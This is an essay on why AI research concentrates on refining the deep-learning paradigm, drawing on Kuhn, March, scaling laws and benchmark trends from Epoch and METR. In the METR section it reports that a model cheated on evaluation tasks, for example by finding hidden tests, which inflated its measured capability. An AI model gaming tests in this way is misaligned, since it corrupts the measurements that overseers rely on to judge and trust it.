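# Exploitation and exploration in AI research: why an established paradigm advances steadily and what it leaves untried

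## What is being claimed about research paradigms?

A paradigm is a shared set of methods, exemplary achievements and standards that researchers in a field use to decide which problems to work on and what counts as solving them. When a paradigm works, most researchers in the field spend their time improving it. This is sensible for each of them, because attempts to make small improvements to a working method usually succeed and new approaches usually fail. But if nearly everyone does this, the field may advance steadily while leaving other methods untried, including some that might have turned out better. AI research since the rise of deep learning looks like a clear example.

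Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, and it has been the leading approach in AI since about 2012. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the training data, so nobody has to write the system's rules by hand. A large language model (LLM) is a deep learning system trained mainly to predict text and then trained further to answer, reason and act. Scaling means improving a model by giving it more parameters, data and computing power, with few changes of method. It is dependable enough that researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's error from its size, data or computing power. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Benchmarks make small gains visible, and they also require a new approach to compete on the same score with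 a method that thousands of people have already tuned.

### Kuhn on normal science

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave the word "paradigm" its present meaning in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He held that a paradigm starts as a particular achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*. In the book's second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, he writes that the achievement must be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival approaches, and must leave them plenty of problems to solve. Kuhn called research that solves these problems without questioning the paradigm "normal science". He also called it mopping up, and thought it occupied most scientists for their whole careers. Newton's theory of gravitation, for instance, contains a constant that Newton himself had no need to estimate. The theory made the constant worth measuring,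 but a century passed before anyone built apparatus that could do it, and a survey Kuhn cites covers some two dozen measurements between 1741 and 1901.

Kuhn argues that normal science seems to progress so rapidly partly because scientists concentrate on problems they should be able to solve if they are clever enough. He compares these problems to puzzles. A jigsaw puzzle has a solution and rules about what counts as one. If someone mixes pieces at random from two boxes, the result may have no solution, so it doesn't test anyone's skill. A paradigm gives scientists a way to choose problems that probably have solutions, and they tend to reject others as metaphysical, as another discipline's business or as too much trouble. Some of the speed of normal science therefore comes from this selection, and a field could have that kind of speed without having the best available method.

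In the chapter that follows *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn grants that normal science has "drastically restricted vision", that scientists often fail to see phenomena that do not fit the paradigm, and that they are often intolerant of other people's new theories. He thought the restriction was worthwhile because it forces people to study some part of nature in a depth they would never otherwise attempt. He describes one case in which persisting with a paradigm succeeded. Eighteenth-century scientists kept failing to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravitation at small distances. The rest kept the law, and in 1750 one of them found out how to apply it to the moon's motion.

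Kuhn had made a bolder claim in 1959, in a lecture called "The Essential Tension" at a University of Utah conference on identifying creative scientific talent. The tension is between tradition and innovation, and he argued that tradition helps produce innovation. In a passage reproduced on the website Art & Organism, he says that for the scientific community as a whole, work inside a well-defined tradition seems to produce more tradition-shattering novelties than work without such standards. His reason is that no other kind of work is so good at isolating the places where something is wrong and keeping people's attention on them. A researcher who knows exactly what the theory predicts can notice a small misfit that someone less bound by the theory would miss. If that is right, researchers who refine a paradigm also help, without intending to, to find its replacement.

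Philosophers were hostile to Kuhn's book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, largely because he seemed to make the choice between theories irrational. The argument about concentration relies only on his description of ordinary research, so it doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved.

### March on exploitation and exploration

Kuhn explains why scientists find normal science absorbing. The usual explanation of why it attracts more effort than the alternatives comes from the study of organisations. James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished two uses of scarce resources. Exploitation is work on improving a method already known to work, and March's examples include refinement, efficiency and execution. Exploration is work on methods whose value is unknown, most of which will fail, and his examples include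 search, experimentation and play. An organisation that only explores ends up with too many half-developed ideas and no particular competence, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a second-rate way of doing things.

March thought organisations come to favour exploitation without anyone deciding that they should. People who refine a familiar procedure find out soon, and fairly exactly, whether the change helped. Trying a new procedure has less certain returns and takes longer to give a less clear answer. The benefits also tend to arrive further from the people who did the work, and may go to another department or firm. So any organisation that learns from experience will learn to exploit faster than it learns to explore.

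The advantage then compounds, because practice makes people better at an activity, which brings more reward and so more practice. March treats performance as depending jointly on how good an activity could be and how competent the organisation currently is at it. In a made-up example where performance is the product of the two, method A could yield 60 and the organisation has 90% mastery of it, while method B could yield 100 and the organisation has 30% mastery. A delivers 54 today and B delivers 30. Everyone who compares results picks A, so mastery of A rises further and nobody sees what B could do. Lock-in is when a method stays dominant because switching is difficult, whether or not it is the best one available.

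March also simulated the problem with 50 members of an organisation who hold beliefs about a reality with 30 yes-or-no features. Members learn from an official code, and the code is updated from the beliefs of members who are more accurate than it is. The organisation ended up knowing more when members adopted the code slowly, because the code can improve only while some members disagree with it, and fast learners stop disagreeing too soon.

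March and Kuhn describe much the same behaviour but expect different things from it. Kuhn held that the restrictions on research relax once the paradigm "ceases to function effectively". March reports a standard assumption from theories of limited rationality that people search for alternatives when their best known option falls below target, and stop searching when it is above. Method A in the example works, keeps improving and never falls below target, so on this assumption people would not search for alternatives, even though B is better. Kuhn's safeguard covers paradigms that break down, but it does much less when a paradigm still works and a better one is possible.

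### The argument in four premises

1. Work inside a productive paradigm pays reliably.
2. Researchers and funders therefore prefer it.
3. Their choices together leave alternatives under-explored.
4. Some of those alternatives would have been worth the effort.

March supports the first three claims in a general form. He wrote about organisations, where a manager can at least try to balance exploration and exploitation, but a research field has no manager. He did say that the same problem recurs for individuals, organisations and wider social systems, though somebody has to check whether this holds for a field like AI.

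The evidence for premise 1 is benchmark scores over the years and how well people predicted a model's performance before training it. The word "reliably" also implies a comparison with new approaches, which is harder to document because people rarely publish failed projects.

Premise 2 is about behaviour. Publication records, careers, grants and investments show what researchers and funders choose, including their choices about the neolabs, which are recently founded, investor-funded companies that put long-term AI research before products. The "therefore" in the premise is harder to establish, since researchers might crowd into one method because it is safe, because their supervisors taught it to them, or because they think it is best. The strongest evidence comes from cases where the rewards changed and we can see whether the choices changed too.

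Premise 3 combines a fact and a judgement in one word. The fact is how concentrated the research is. One can measure this by, for instance, thematic diversity: how many topics a body of research covers, how evenly it covers them, and how different they are from each other. A field in which nearly all work follows one approach is a monoculture. Studies outside AI have looked for the mechanism directly. *Exploration and Exploitation in Product Innovation*, for example, uses data on actual innovations to test March's claim that exploitation competes with exploration. The judgement is that the field explores too little. Making it requires some idea of the right amount of exploration, which counting papers can't provide. Formal models of how researchers divide their effort are an attempt to provide it. If 90% of a field of 100,000 people work on one method, the field is heavily concentrated, but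 10,000 people are still doing something else, which may or may not be enough.

Premise 4 is the hardest to test, since it concerns research that nobody did. Some neglected methods later won, but people remember those and forget the ones that deserved neglect. The premise is also ambiguous. An alternative can be worth trying because the chance of a large gain justified the effort, even if the attempt then fails, or because it would have worked. Critics of concentration need only the first, weaker reading, but their examples usually illustrate the second. People who defend the concentration also direct most of their objections at this premise. They argue that the leading method still produces results, so every hour spent elsewhere gives up a lot of progress.

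### Three meanings of "incremental"

Both critics and defenders call progress within a paradigm incremental. The word can mean that the steps are small, that they are predictable, or that they keep the method unchanged. These properties often occur together, so people shift from one meaning to another.

An advance's size, its predictability and the novelty of its method can vary independently. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored OpenAI's original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price, 15 months after GPT-4 came out. He was praising his own product, but a tenfold fall in price is a large change, and it did not take a new method. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes a passage in which Amodei credits such gains to a constant flow of large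 and small ideas, including tweaks to the Transformer, the basic network design that he says all of today's models use. Any one of those tweaks might have failed, so the individual steps were unpredictable even though together they moved in a steady direction. A first trial of a quite different method on a toy problem would be a tiny step, even though it would change everything about how the system works.

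Kuhn says that in normal science researchers can often predict the result so easily that it holds little interest, while how to reach it remains very much in doubt. The same can be true in AI, where a lab may be confident that next year's model will score higher but have no idea which of its current experiments will produce the improvement.

The four premises rely on different meanings. Premise 1 requires returns to be predictable, at least on average, and premise 3 requires steps that keep the method. Neither requires the steps to be small, so evidence that AI has made enormous progress does not by itself count against the argument, and evidence that most papers report tiny gains gives it little support.

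### Where does a paradigm end?

To identify "steps that keep the method", one has to be able to tell when the method has changed. This is hard, as the move from chat models to reasoning models shows.

A chat model is an LLM trained on a great deal of text, then trained a little further to answer helpfully. To make a reasoning model, developers start with the same kind of system and apply reinforcement learning, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as training through trial and error, so that the model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are the standard examples. Reasoning models can explore several ideas, check their steps and correct mistakes, and they use far more computing power on each answer than chat models do.

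Whether developers changed paradigm when they began spending computing power as the model answers, instead of when it trains, depends on how narrowly the term is used. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) calls this "a new paradigm" that gained attention because good training data had become harder to find. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) treats computing power at training time and at answering time as the two main dimensions along which people scale the same kind of model, and on that broader view very little changed. Amodei holds both views. Under the heading "Shifting the paradigm", he explains that every so often the thing that developers scale "changes a bit", or they add a new type of scaling.

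*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sums up the relation in a schematic formula:

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx f(\alpha \log C_{\text{train}} + \beta \log C_{\text{test}})$$

Here $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ are the computing power spent on training and on answering, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much each counts. Multiplying $C_{\text{test}}$ by some factor $k$ helps as much as multiplying $C_{\text{train}}$ by $k^{\beta/\alpha}$, so a smaller model that computes for longer before answering can match a larger one that answers at once. The guide calls this a fundamental shift, but the formula puts the old and new approaches on a single curve, as one would expect if the paradigm had stayed the same and gained a second quantity to scale.

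Claims about research paradigms are unclear partly because computer scientists use the word "paradigm" more loosely than Kuhn did. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025), which examines how they adopted the term, stresses that Kuhn expected a mature science to have one dominant paradigm at a time. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of crowdsourcing research, cites deep learning in computer vision as one application of Kuhn's model and then says that prompting large pretrained models also brought paradigm shifts.

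Kuhn's 1969 postscript is more helpful than either. He admitted that he had used "paradigm" in two senses: for everything a community shares, including its beliefs, values and techniques, and for the concrete solved problems its members imitate. Reasoning models fit that distinction rather well. LLM researchers kept most of what they shared, while o1 and R1 gave them a new example to copy. *Deep Think with Confidence* (August 2025) already listed Kimi K1.5, Qwen3 and Grok-4, from three other developers, alongside them. Kuhn also wrote that scientific communities nest inside one another, and that a revolution may not seem revolutionary to anyone outside a group of perhaps fewer than twenty-five people. He said that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners first, and a subject matter only through them.

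Whether AI is a monoculture depends on how broadly one defines the paradigm. If the paradigm is deep learning, the field has kept to it since about 2012, and the alternatives are methods that use many-layered networks in a minor role or not at all. If the paradigm is the LLM, the alternatives also include neural networks that learn mainly from something other than text. If it is the chat model of 2023, reasoning models were the untried alternative, and the field adopted them almost immediately.

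## Why does progress inside a working paradigm come in steady steps?

The argument about concentration assumes that work inside the paradigm reliably produces progress, however broadly the paradigm is defined. This is often untrue of individual projects, but it is more plausible for a field as a whole, because a field runs many projects at once and their good and bad luck tends to cancel out. AI developers can also estimate in advance how much a larger model will help. When improvements become harder to find, a well-funded field can pay for a larger search.

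### Many small bets

Suppose a field runs 100 projects in a year, and each has a 50% chance of improving the leading method's performance by 1%. If the gains multiply, the typical result is 50 successes, which multiply performance by $1.01^{50}$, or about 1.64. Luck makes little difference, because the number of successes will be between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, and performance will then be between 1.49 and 1.82 times where it started.

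Now suppose the 100 projects are long shots, and each has a 1-in-200 chance of making the method 2.7 times as good. Since gains multiply, it is natural to add them up as logarithms, and by that measure the two sets of projects are worth the same:

$$100 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \ln 1.01 \;\approx\; 100 \times \tfrac{1}{200} \times \ln 2.7 \;\approx\; 0.50$$

But there is a 61% chance ($0.995^{100}$) that every long shot fails and the year produces nothing. There is about a 30% chance that exactly one succeeds, and a 9% chance that at least two succeed and make the method at least seven times as good.

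For $n$ independent projects that each succeed with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the total logarithmic gain, as a fraction of its mean, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

This comes to 10% for the small improvements and 141% for the long shots. A field would have to run about 19,900 long shots for their total to be as steady as the total from 100 small improvements.

Averaging makes progress steady but not faster. The mean final level is higher for the long shots, at 2.33 against 1.65, because their rare successes are so large. A funder who could back dozens of such fields might therefore prefer the long shots, though a laboratory that has to show results every year probably wouldn't.

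The calculation assumes that gains multiply, but in AI they do so only partly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much computing power several improvements each save when training a language model. They started from an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text one piece at a time. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but combining the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain. A similar discount would turn the 1.64 in the example into about 1.4.

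It also assumes that projects succeed or fail independently. If all 100 rest on the same mistaken belief, they can all fail together, and running more of them doesn't help.

### Scaling laws

Averaging could make progress steady in any large field. AI has an additional source of steadiness, which is that developers can buy improvement at a roughly known rate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their final errors:

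$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the loss from having a finite model and finite data, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly these terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

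With $\alpha = 0.34$, ten times the parameters multiplies the second term by $10^{-0.34} \approx 0.46$. A second tenfold increase cuts the term to 21% of its original value, and a third cuts it to under 10%. Developers can plan around the gain because it is proportionally the same each time, though the absolute gain more than halves with each step.

A developer with a fixed budget also has to divide it between a larger model and more data. Training compute (the total number of calculations) is about $C = 6ND$. *Chinchilla* was the name of the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their answer, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) goes through the derivation. One replaces $D$ with $C/6N$, differentiates the loss with respect to $N$, and sets the result to zero. This gives

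$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal, the model and the data should grow at the same rate, so the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with the compute budget.

The form of this law has held up better than its first fitted values. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 data points they recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure.

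| | $E$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | about 20 |

The original team had averaged its errors where it should have summed them, which made the fitting program stop too early, as one of its lead authors confirmed. The team had also rounded $\beta$ to 0.28 in the paper, which inflates the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. But it had not relied on this fit to train Chinchilla. It trained the model on about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with its two other estimation methods.

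With the corrected values, a developer who uses ten times as much compute and divides it well cuts the reducible loss (everything except $E$) to about 66% of its previous value. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 49 times as much compute.

Other work suggests limits on how far one can trust such predictions. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the formula to a different dataset and got $\alpha = \beta = 0.353$. For a budget at which Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gives an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, theirs gives 70 billion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes Hoffmann and colleagues' data well when fitted to all of it, but predicts increasingly badly when researchers fit it to small training runs and extrapolate to the much larger ones that developers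 most want to know about.

An earlier scaling law led to a worse mistake. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing training data more slowly than Hoffmann and colleagues later advised. Gundlach and colleagues explain that Kaplan's exponents were wrong partly because they were fitted to small models. They estimate that at 2023 levels of compute, switching from Kaplan's recommendation to Hoffmann's reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, although they don't know how many developers had followed Kaplan. Averaging can't correct a mistake like this when developers share it. Every large model trained on Kaplan's advice would have improved predictably with scale while wasting much of its compute.

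### Rising effort

If each gain costs more than the one before, progress should slow down unless someone keeps paying more. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that someone usually does. They write growth as a product:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective number of researchers}$$

Growth can therefore stay constant while research productivity falls, if the number of researchers rises fast enough. The working paper's best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. Achieving that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers the working paper, reports that semiconductor research productivity falls by about 6.8% a year, which halves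 it roughly every ten years.

How productive researchers appear depends on what one counts as a unit of progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant exponential growth as the benchmark. Going from one billion transistors on a chip to two billion adds a thousand times as many as going from one million to two million, so researchers have become far more productive if one counts transistors added. The objection seems right, but it doesn't refute the narrower point that maintaining the same percentage growth took much more effort.

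In AI, most of the rising effort is compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. On the corrected Chinchilla exponents, that growth would cut reducible loss by about 22% every year. If compute grew by a fixed amount each year instead, the yearly percentage cut would shrink towards zero. So steady progress comes from the way compute budgets grow as well as from the method.

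If, as March's theory holds, organisations look for alternatives only when performance falls below target, a field that can always add people or computers may stay on target long after the returns to its method have declined. This gives the paradigm's critics more reason to worry. Bloom and colleagues' figures show that one cannot judge a method's health by its growth rate, but they do not show whether a different approach to chips would have done better.

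### How steady has AI progress been?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fits a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year, and every model is within 2.2 points of it, or about eight weeks of progress.

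The line is remarkably steady, even though its individual steps vary in size. OpenAI's o1 beat the previous record in this series by 6 points, while GPT-5 Pro beat it by 0.3. A steady line is roughly what we would expect from averaging such uneven steps.

The slope has changed, though. Epoch AI's separate line for record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises only 6 points a year. When o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, so the date and size of the change depend somewhat on how one divides the data.

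Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for the break more carefully, by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later data. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines with a jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. This held for the ECI, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can do. The researchers found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so reinforcement learning is easy to apply.

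If chat models and reasoning models belong to different paradigms, progress in each follows a fairly straight line. If both belong to the LLM paradigm, its progress more than doubled in speed within a few months, which is unsteady even though it was better than expected.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in a unit that is easier to picture, the time a human expert needs to do a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. Its original analysis covered models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted the growth in horizons much better than a straight line.

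METR first estimated that time horizons double about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a commentary on METR's 2026 revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It attributes the faster growth to developers scaling up reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up too much of the available compute to keep expanding so quickly.

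There is some evidence that reasoning accounts for much of the speed. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without writing out intermediate steps. Under this condition, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of only about three minutes, and horizons have doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two numbers are only loosely comparable, but the slower trend suggests that the underlying networks are improving steadily while developers' methods of using them improve faster.

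The most recent part of METR's curve is the least certain. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated, for example by finding a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run with the same setup.

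METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used for a November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data on its own research work show time horizons, at 80% reliability, growing far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the steady exponential partly reflects the use of tasks that are easy to score.

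Anthropic's progress may have sped up again. METR worked inside the company from August to October 2026 and examined results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

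This is compatible with Epoch's straight line, which tracks the record across all companies, because one company can catch up quickly while the overall record rises at its usual pace. OpenAI made ten of the 13 reasoning models on the line and Anthropic made one. On Epoch's public scores, Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Those rates are based on only three models and would change with different endpoints.

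A faster trend is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

### Which innovations produced the gains?

The evidence so far mostly concerns how well models perform. Gundlach and colleagues argue that performance rose steadily while nearly all the improvement in method came from one or two inventions.

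In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, doubling efficiency every eight months. To find out which algorithms were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten.

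They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, and found that the gap between them widens with scale. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. Replacing all the newer components of the Transformer with older ones, by contrast, made almost no difference to how quickly it improved with scale. When they extended these trends to the compute of 2023, the gains came out as follows:

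| Change | Saving in compute | Share of total logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Hoffmann's division of compute | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is less steady than the smooth exponential curve, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

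The study's largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure comes from a very long extrapolation and is sensitive to small errors in the LSTM's measured rate of improvement. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so part of the Transformer's advantage may come from that practice rather than its design. The study did not test better training data. Its total falls short of Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5, and many small improvements could account for some of the difference. The analysis also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. I would not rely on the 88% figure, but the finding that a few changes account for most of the progress would hold even if that figure were quite far off.

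A single invention can look like years of steady progress because its advantage grows with compute, and compute has grown steadily. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. If developers train such models with more compute every year, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything new. Their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at a constant factor of two.

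### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly contributed more than a century of progress at once, and another five that contributed between ten and a hundred years.

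The largest jumps often came with a new method. *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress* gives the example of sending a short message across the Atlantic. The first telegraph cable, in 1858, reduced the time this took by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Improving ships would not have achieved that in any reasonable time.

These cases show that large jumps happen, but not how often. AI Impacts (2015) states that it did not choose its trends arbitrarily and was not trying to estimate the frequency of jumps rigorously. Some important inventions also produced no jump in the measure people cared about. Penicillin was a completely new treatment for syphilis, but AI Impacts found that it produced no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from the disease.

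### How a smooth line can hide jumps

National death rates add up many patients who fall ill, get treatment and die at different times, so a sudden change in treatment need not produce a sudden change in the total. AI indices add up many tasks, with a similar effect. In the model behind Epoch's mathematics index, the chance that an AI system answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

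where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ measures how sharply the question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Raising $P$ from 10% to 90% takes an increase in ability of about $4.4/a$. If $a$ is large, systems go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding over a small range of ability. If the questions also vary evenly in difficulty, different questions make this jump at different times and the average score climbs smoothly.

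In METR's data, for example, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needed one particular task done could have seen no progress for years and then a complete solution in a single release.

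A line through record-setting models can similarly hide changes of method. It includes only the best model at each date, so it leaves out the weaker early versions of a new method. If one method's gains are slowing while another's are accelerating, the record passes from the first to the second, and the line may keep rising at a similar rate throughout.

This makes it risky to judge a new method by an early trial. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation whose benefits grow with scale may look modest in a small experiment, and that some algorithms might even do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A researcher who tried such an algorithm on a small budget would see it clearly fail and have little reason to ask for a larger budget.

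## Why do researchers choose the safer project, and what changes their choice?

A failed trial sets a researcher back even if the idea was good. A researcher a few years past her doctorate who wants a permanent post can extend the method everyone in her field uses, which will probably give her a paper, or spend the same months on a method nobody has got to work. What she should do depends on how journals, reviewers, funders and employers treat each outcome. The best measurements of this come from biomedicine, where databases record which chemicals and topics each paper deals with, so unusual work can be compared with ordinary work across millions of papers.

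### What a risky paper earns

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, built a network of the chemicals mentioned in about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers. Two chemicals are linked if a paper mentions them together. A later paper can repeat a known link, make a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a chemical that is new to the network. The team also distinguished links within a cluster of closely related chemicals from links between clusters.

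| Kind of work | Share of published links, 1983–2008 | Mean citations per paper | Success rate needed to match repeat work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known link | 85.8% | 8.38 | – |
| New link between known chemicals | 12.4% | 11.00 | 76% as high |
| Jump to a new chemical | 1.8% | 12.90 | 65% as high |

The last column is calculated for a scientist who cares only about citations. The expected citations from a project are the chance that it produces a paper multiplied by the average number of citations such a paper gets. Jumps therefore yield at least as many expected citations as repeat work if they succeed at least 8.38/12.90, or 65%, as often. If repeat projects succeed 80% of the time, jumps have to succeed 52% of the time. Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that risky projects succeed so often, and conclude that repeat work is probably the best way to collect citations. But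 their data contain only published papers, so this conclusion rests on their judgement of failure rates, which they could not measure.

The missing failures also affect the first column, so scientists may be less cautious than their publications indicate. New links and jumps make up 14% of published work, but if repeat work is twice as likely to be published as new work, they made up about 25% of what scientists attempted.

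The shares in the table hardly changed in 25 years, even though the number of possible new links for each known link rose from 22 to 188. Foster and colleagues infer that scientists increasingly prefer established knowledge to new opportunities. This inference seems hasty, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, and most pairs have nothing interesting to do with each other. Foster and colleagues argue that scientists are missing opportunities even if the overwhelming majority of new links can be ruled out in advance, but their data don't show how many of the remaining links were worth studying.

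Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists occasionally take risks, even if repeat work is rewarded best, because they hope for extraordinary recognition, which citations alone don't capture. They studied the papers that 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry published in the 30 years before they won. These papers contained more jumps and more new links within clusters than the average paper did. The comparison can't show that taking such risks is a good choice, because prizes go to people whose risks succeeded. Foster and colleagues leave open whether high achievers take more risks, have more foresight or are luckier.

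Averages also understate the risk for someone who needs a job. Suppose our researcher has time for five projects and needs three papers to be a serious candidate. Safe projects succeed 80% of the time and risky ones 40% of the time. Her chance of reaching three papers is 94% with five safe projects and 32% with five risky ones. If a risky paper is worth three times as much to science as a safe one, five risky projects contribute 50% more on average, but she would be unwise to choose them. Replacing only one safe project with a risky one lowers her chance from 94% to 88%. She might well accept that, which suggests that people will mostly take risks once they have some safe work under way.

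### When recognition comes too late

She also needs people to notice the paper before she applies. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined how long this takes, using 661,643 research articles from every discipline published in 2001. They measured a paper's novelty by its reference list. If the paper cites two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, it has made a new combination, and the combination counts for more if the journals are far apart:

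$$\text{Novelty} = \sum_{\text{new pairs } i,j} (1 - \cos_{ij})$$

Here $\cos_{ij}$ is close to 1 if papers in the previous three years cited journals $i$ and $j$ alongside the same other journals, and close to 0 if they didn't. A first pairing of two journals therefore adds almost nothing to the score if they are similar and almost a full point if they are very different.

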